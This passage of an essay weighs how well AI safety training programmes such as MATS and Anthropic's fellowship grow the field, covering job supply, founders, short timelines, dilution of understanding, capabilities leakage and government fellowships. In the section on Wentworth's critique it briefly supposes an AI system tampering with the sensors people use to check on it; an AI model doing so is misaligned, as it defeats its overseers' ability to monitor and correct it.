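| 2 | 1,125 | 2,500 | 25% | 875 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 750 | 2,500 | 45% | 1,375 | 0.5 |

The result ranges from six people per post to two posts per person. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about the size of the field, for which Zurek could find no reliable 2026 estimate. Many of the posts are unsuitable for junior researchers, which makes competition stiffer than the table suggests. But many fellows are students who aren't looking for a job yet, which reduces it. Most MATS alumni find work in the area, so any shortage of posts probably affects mainly graduates of less selective programmes.

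### Generalists and policy staff

Kairos and Constellation argue that the field is shorter of generalists, who run programmes, operations and organisations, than of researchers. From their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, they report that a research vacancy often draws dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often draw hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer are qualified. They run the Generator Residency, which trains generalists, so they have a stake in this conclusion. Zurek, using other sources, also reports that generalists are hard to hire. An organisation can hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but it usually wants a programme manager who already knows AI safety. Heads of operations are especially scarce, and without one an organisation may be unable to hire more researchers.

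In 2025, Christopher Clay, who had struggled to find a way into the field after a fellowship for school students, blamed the training system. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers. He argued that someone who narrowly misses the bar for research might be outstanding at advocacy or government work, but the system rejects that person before anyone finds out. A manager who hires for technical work replied that they would still prefer a researcher, because researchers can learn to manage people, while professional managers rarely learn enough of the technical side to set priorities.

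Employers may also be worsening the shortage by looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the AI safety community. When a reader doubted this, she explained that such people are hard to find because they have no common job title or meeting place. Another commenter disagreed, noting that the environmental movement has been building its field for over a century and that labour, religious and health movements also have networks of organisers. The objection is a good reason to search harder, but it doesn't settle how much knowledge of AI safety these jobs need.

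The shortage may not last. Since the spring, MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and the Generator Residency planned to train 15 to 30 people in its first cohort. Only a few hundred people hold generalist jobs in the field, so cohorts of that size could close the gap quickly. Someone choosing a career now will probably benefit less from the shortage than one would expect from the 2026 figures.

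Much less is known about policy. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy roles and guesses that they train several hundred people a year, but she found almost no current public information about what employers need, and the fullest account dates from 2023. Unpublished data she saw suggested that employers want people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and experienced political operators. Teichman's interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works. Many policy jobs require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree.

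Displacement matters less in government than in a research institute, even though the number of posts is fixed. A recruit who joins a senator's staff probably displaces someone who would have paid little attention to AI risk, whereas one who joins METR displaces another safety researcher.

### Kidd's case for founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argues that if places are scarce, the field could recruit people who create them. He says that at MATS, applications from mentors are growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers it deploys is growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of fellow applications per deployed researcher triples in three years. Kidd wants the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. If it grew at 25% a year, the rate for researchers deployed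 by MATS, it would grow sixfold in that time.

Kidd blames incentives. Researchers get more status, and often more pay and better access to advisers, than people who start organisations. People who worry about catastrophe also tend to be cautious, which makes them less suited to launching companies, and grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. Kidd admits that he has a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and less evidence than he would like.

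Kidd's growth figures show that MATS could train more people if it had more capacity of its own. They don't support his broader claim, because they don't show that anyone would employ those people. Most of the successful founders he lists, including Hobbhahn and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, work in research-heavy roles. Kidd takes this as a sign of the prestige of research, but it may equally mean that founding a good research organisation requires research ability. In that case, research fellowships are already training founders. If the 10% of earlier MATS alumni who co-founded organisations did so in pairs, and each organisation employed ten other people, every hundred alumni would have created 50 jobs for other people.

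An experienced grant evaluator replied that anyone who only wants the field to grow should join a large existing organisation, which can take on many people. The evaluator agreed that more people should found organisations, but only if they understand the problem well, because no market will correct a nonprofit that does useless work. Kidd answered that a great founder would still expand research more by starting something new.

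Zurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and nobody has the data to settle the question. She guesses that at most a few dozen organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few of them have much impact. The field may have enough would-be founders but too little support for them. Bergal's claim about marginal hires is uncertain for the same reason, since it assumes that many of them could found a good organisation.

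### AI companies as trainers and employers

AI companies can pay for posts that donors can't, and they have also recruited newcomers directly. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which it ran with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, split equally between a stipend and computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

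The grants were part of a project to control AI systems smarter than people, for which OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team behind the project and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Computing power limited a team in that position more than staffing did, so another researcher would have added little.

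OpenAI (2026) has since opened a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI does not promise them a job in the announcement.

Anthropic runs a larger programme that leads more directly to employment. Since early 2025, more than 200 fellows have taken part, each working for four months on research proposed by Anthropic mentors. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full time on safety. If that share holds for all 200, Anthropic will have hired about 70 of them. Each fellow receives about $15,000 a month for computing and, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, a stipend of $3,850 a week. Over four months, that comes to about $125,000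 per fellow, or roughly $360,000 per person hired, not counting the mentors' time.

Anthropic observes fellows closely for four months, which gives it the evidence about candidates that Teichman's interviewees said they lacked. The programme is also extremely selective, with an acceptance rate of about 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications (cleverhack, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, 2026). People that strong would often have found safety work elsewhere, and Anthropic would presumably have filled many of the posts without the fellowship. The 35% is therefore good evidence that the company can absorb trainees, but weak evidence that the fellowship adds 70 people to the field. Whether safety work inside an AI company helps or harms is a separate dispute.

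### Will newcomers be useful in time?

A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems that do research, because the systems will have moved further ahead by the time these people have learned enough to contribute. The commenter would already put less effort into recruiting beginners.

Bergal partly concedes the point for high-school students. She says others, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of first getting involved. Kairos has revised its own estimate from 1–3 years to 5–9 months, which it says is mainly because of a stronger sense of urgency. Some people now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to start sooner. But Kairos's estimate covers only the most promising participants, such as the top tenth in SPAR, so a typical beginner will take longer.

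Even five months is a long time if the latest forecasts are right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

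Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many sceptics remain. The table shows how many months of research someone recruited at the start of January 2027 could do before AI takes over the work.

| AI takes over research | Useful after 5 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
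| Mid-2028 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| End of 2029 | 31 | 27 | 24 |

The BlueDot calculation assumed five years of work per recruit. If each recruit instead works for seven months, its most favourable result falls from 14 years of direct work per staff-year to 1.6. At three months it falls to 0.7, below break-even. Someone already doing research can work for the whole of the coming year. If Lifland and colleagues are right, training beginners for technical research is hard to justify unless they are exceptionally quick, and Kidd's eight-year plan for expanding the field would come far too late.

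The original commenter agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications than to research. Another commenter had replied that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the risks and making it easier for countries and companies to coordinate. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues also assumes no deliberate slowdown, though they urge governments and companies to bring one about. A policy recruit who helped bring about a slowdown would give every other recruit more time.

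Short timelines also favour people who need little training. cleverhack reports that Anthropic now offers established technical leaders paid research placements of six weeks to six months, and that the Generator Residency has produced a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Experienced recruits can begin sooner, and some can supervise the juniors the field has already trained.

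## Do programmes send people into the wrong work?

A recruit can enter the field and find a job, yet do work whose quality (q in the formula) is close to zero, or cause a large harm (H). Critics say that newcomers drift towards easy problems and weaken the field's understanding. They also say that some recruits end up building more powerful AI, and that placing others in government reduces political trust in the field.

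### Easy problems and hard ones

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, made the first charge in December 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that most of the field is streetlighting, which means working on problems because they are tractable rather than because they matter.

His main explanation is selection. Two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is easy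 to see that Bob is making progress on something, but very hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

This could change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and 10% of the first group stay, compared with 60% of the second. Of the 35 who remain, 86% work on easy problems. If they become mentors and the next 100 newcomers choose problems in the same proportions as their mentors, 97% of those who stay will work on easy problems. Fellowships may speed this up, because they attach newcomers to established researchers.

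Wentworth concedes that the model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. It can therefore explain why people concentrate on tractable work, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong to. He relies on separate technical arguments for that claim, which he links to but does not repeat.

Wentworth also describes people who give up sooner than Alice, such as Carol, who notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that her work will help make near-term AI systems safe and that those systems can solve the rest. Wentworth calls this a rationalisation. But if AI systems take over research as soon as Lifland and colleagues expect, whether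 people can trust those systems with safety research becomes a central question, and Carol's justification may be a reasonable plan.

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He says effective altruism clubs at universities have brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who lack the skill to start making progress on the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though not necessarily the credentials, since his own highest degree is a bachelor's. He would also give them a community largely separate from the present field. He has tried training people instead and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

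His evidence is his own experience of the people he has talked to and the crowd at ILIAD, a theory conference. If he is right, the student groups that a quarter of Coefficient Giving's respondents credited were largely recruiting the wrong people. That would count against much existing field-building, but not against a programme that recruited physicists.

Wentworth had praised the ILIAD conference, but one of its organisers rejected his blanket dismissal. The organiser defended research on debate and interpretability, and thought alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour had probably influenced policy more than long theoretical essays. A researcher who shares some of Wentworth's doubts added that mainstream work at least tests its ideas on real systems, whereas theorists can easily fool themselves with a beautiful idea.

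These are good reasons for someone to do tractable work, but we can't infer from them where the next researcher should go. Another commenter agreed that such work is valuable but argued that theory is still the better choice at the margin because far fewer people work on it. This weaker version of Wentworth's claim is harder to answer, and it is the one that matters to a programme choosing its next mentor.

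The choice of mentor matters so much because trainees mostly work on what mentors offer. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly, and treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. Projects at MATS have moved towards experiments. One commenter counted about six mentors in an early programme who studied what makes a system an agent with goals of its own. A recent programme had five mentors under the heading of agency, but only two worked on that question.

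Another commenter recalls that a third to a half of the projects in MATS's fifth programme were in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. The commenter thought this was far too many and gives MATS credit for cutting back afterwards.

A harsher critic said MATS had thrown out nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two people. He said dropping them was a tough decision, which MATS had made with advice from a committee that included experts in their field. The critic still thinks MATS's priorities are wrong, but also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered.

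A MATS mentor found most projects at a recent poster session shallow and blamed incentives. Fellows have about three months and a career to start, so their safest choice is a project that produces something employers can recognise. The mentor now looks for fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. Few people can do that, which suggests that longer funding might help people like Alice more than better advice would.

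### Do larger cohorts understand less?

Dilution is a fall in the average understanding or quality of a field's members as the field grows. An influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because of the risk of dilution. In May 2023 MATS responded to critics who said that programmes like it trained more people than the field could employ, supplied workers to the AI industry, and filled the field with naive or overly deferential people.

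MATS responded to the last charge by saying that it made people think for themselves. It told participants to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views. A month into the in-person phase, each participant had to submit a plan explaining what threat their project addressed and how the project would help. Participants spent more time with each other than with their mentors, and several had switched mentors when their interests changed. MATS also required participants to know the material from an introductory AI safety course before they arrived.

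Kidd is less worried about dilution. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he argues that selective programmes and grantmakers can enforce high standards later, and notes that the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year without apparent concern. The comparison with companies is weak because a company soon learns whether its new staff can build a product that sells, while a safety organisation may not discover for years that its new staff have misunderstood the problem.

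Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, disagreed with Kidd in late 2025. He said that the median MATS participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of the participants could not explain by the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk. He wrote that recent participants might be better at machine learning but were worse contributors to the field.

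He blames the rewards. Research jobs at AI companies are among the best paid and most prestigious anywhere, so a programme that leads to them attracts people who want the job and learn to look like good candidates. Companies also have the most money for hiring, which pushes programmes towards supplying the people they need. On his account, a falling acceptance rate is not reassuring, because the rate would fall if more people applied for the wrong reasons.

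Kidd thinks the claim about half the participants is false. He says that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores have all risen. But he agrees that the average participant now spends much more time on experiments and less on strategy than three years ago, and that more mentors care mainly about the ability to carry out research. He thinks this is good. MATS has offered strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few people attended. The two men agree on much of what has changed but disagree about whether it has harmed the field.

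Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes partly agreed with each side. In the eighth, they met some participants who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. They guessed that quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the fourth. They had to take an online safety course before the fourth programme but not before the eighth, so MATS seems to have relaxed one of the safeguards it relied on in 2023.

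*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, one of the unsigned MATS analyses, compares the ratings that mentors gave.

| MATS programme | Participants rated | Mean rating (of 10) | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 95 | 7.2 | 22% |
| Seventh | 76 | 7.3 | 33% |
| Eighth | 106 | 7.2 | 25% |
| Ninth | 93 | 7.5 | 40% |

The ratings show no decline, and the ninth programme looks somewhat better than the others, but the ratings can't settle the dispute. Each one averages four scores, for subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The unsigned MATS analyses also report that mentors tend to give a person similar scores on all four, so a cohort could easily have better engineers who understood AI safety less well without the average showing it. The mentors also changed, and the comparison starts after the early programmes that Habryka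 prefers. The coding scores are even weaker evidence because they did not predict mentors' ratings.

Averages may also be the wrong thing to compare. A commenter suggested that early participants were worse on average but more varied, and so included more of the exceptional people who matter most. Suppose early participants had an average ability of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, later ones have an average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1, and only people above 3 change the field. Then 2.3% of early participants would be above 3, compared with 0.35% of later ones. An early cohort of 40 would contain 0.9 such people on average, and a later cohort of 120 would contain 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show how a programme could become less valuable while every published measure improved.

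MATS now tests applicants' views as well as their skills. For summer 2026 it asked them to rank AI risks and scored their answers against a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, from the same unsigned set, reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top-scoring fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. High scorers may have been stronger in other ways, which would explain some of the gap. The test also rewards agreement, whether applicants fake it out of ambition or sincerely defer to others' views.

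### Capabilities leakage

Capabilities leakage occurs when people trained for AI safety go on to make AI systems more powerful. MATS argued in 2023 that it caused little of this. Only 10% of its participants were undergraduates, and most of the rest were already studying machine learning or a related subject and would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship, which put off people who mainly wanted money. It judged that adding one safety researcher was worth adding five to ten capabilities researchers, partly because, in its view, much capabilities work is pointless.

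MATS later reported, in a comment under Bergal's post, that it had eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. It also raised the break-even point to about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, while allowing that ten "isn't crazy". Neither break-even figure comes with a derivation, but the conclusion doesn't need that much precision. At eight to one, the alumni who go into capabilities cancel the benefit only if each does as much harm as eight safety researchers do good.

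The trend is less reassuring. In the survey MATS published in 2024, about 56 respondents were doing alignment work and one was working on capabilities. The two figures come from different methods, which may explain some of the change. They also depend on what counts as safety. Another commenter argued that some work on making today's models behave well should count as capabilities work, because it helps companies move faster without solving the problem for much more powerful systems.

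A commenter defended MATS with an example. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each. The ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the trainees went into capabilities research.

Whether that is good news depends on what safety work needs. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after 50,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. The table adds a case in which 450 trainees split between safety and capabilities work at the eight-to-one ratio MATS reports.

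| Case | Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Years until dangerous AI | Safety researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.00 | 5,000 |
| 500 added to each | 10,500 | 1,500 | 4.76 | 7,143 |
| 400 to safety, 50 to capabilities | 10,050 | 1,400 | 4.98 | 6,965 |

If s is the number of safety researchers, c the number of capabilities researchers and K the capabilities work required, the safety work done in time is s × K/c. For a given K, only the ratio of s to c matters, so the example is reassuring if the work can be divided among extra people. But legislation, regulation and shifts in public opinion take calendar time, and so does a line of thought that one person has to follow to the end. For these, adding 500 people to each side loses nearly three months with no benefit in return. At eight to one the loss is about nine days, small enough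 to ignore in most cases.

This arithmetic assumes everyone is average, but the most serious version of the charge is about people who were not. Another commenter under Bergal's post claimed that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to take existential risk seriously. The commenter argued that if we count these companies, field-building has probably done much more harm than good.

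Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits the same way. One benefit he named is a long public record of worrying about the problem for altruistic reasons, which people now draw on in working out what to do about AI. He still finds it plausible that the net effect is negative. Bergal agrees with his reasoning but is more optimistic. She thinks that without the movement the world would face the same risks with less understanding, and that new programmes can do little to speed up an industry that already attracts so much money and talent.

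Bergal's second point is persuasive for ordinary recruits but less so for founders. Advocates credit MATS with Apollo Research because one alumnus started it. By the same reasoning, they should blame field-building when a recruit starts a company that works against safety. Kidd knows of only two start-ups with roots in AI safety that sell training tasks to AI companies, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka expects many more such start-ups, because selling training tasks has only recently become very profitable.

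Someone who helped with recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalls that the participant whose mind they most clearly changed then left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. They still guess that the workshops did more good than harm, but they worry that a recruiter who spends a few hours with someone has little idea what that person will do over a career that may last decades. Habryka's rough test is whether a programme puts people where incentives favour building more powerful AI or where they favour helping others understand what is happening.

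80,000 Hours has faced this charge over its job board, which lists jobs at AI companies. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, argued that it should remove OpenAI from the board, citing the company's broken promise of computing power for safety and its agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs, arguing that it matters who fills them, and left out jobs that mainly advance capabilities. This policy is sensible if job titles are a good guide to the work, but a company can reassign people after it hires them, as OpenAI did with the team it disbanded in May 2024.

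### Placing people in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022 with money from what is now Coefficient Giving, places people with technical expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It trains and pays them, and they work for the host organisation.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, some of them in offices that were shaping AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as biased algorithms, towards speculative ones. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Rules aimed at extreme risks, such as requiring a licence to train large models,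 might protect both companies from smaller competitors.

Horizon answered that it does not promote particular policies. Private funders have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, so the arrangement was not new. The financial ties were real, but the companies have not acted as if rules about extreme risks suited them. OpenAI, for example, opposed California's SB-1047. The conflict of interest is a better argument for disclosing who pays a fellow than for ending the fellowships.

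Horizon's defence makes it harder to credit the programme with reducing AI risk. If fellows promote no particular view, they bring Congress expertise, and their effect on AI safety depends on how their employers use it. Horizon is also one of the programmes at which Thomas-Walters found no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of its alumni would have gone into technology policy without it.

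The political damage has probably grown since 2023. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism in a dispute over military use of its models. He was not targeting Horizon, but an official who already regards effective altruism as an opponent has a reason to distrust advice from a fellow whose salary came from Coefficient Giving, and the suspicion may spread to policy staff who never took its money. Nobody has estimated the size of this damage. Programmes could reduce it by recruiting people already respected in either party and by finding other donors, though few in the field are large enough to replace Coefficient Giving.
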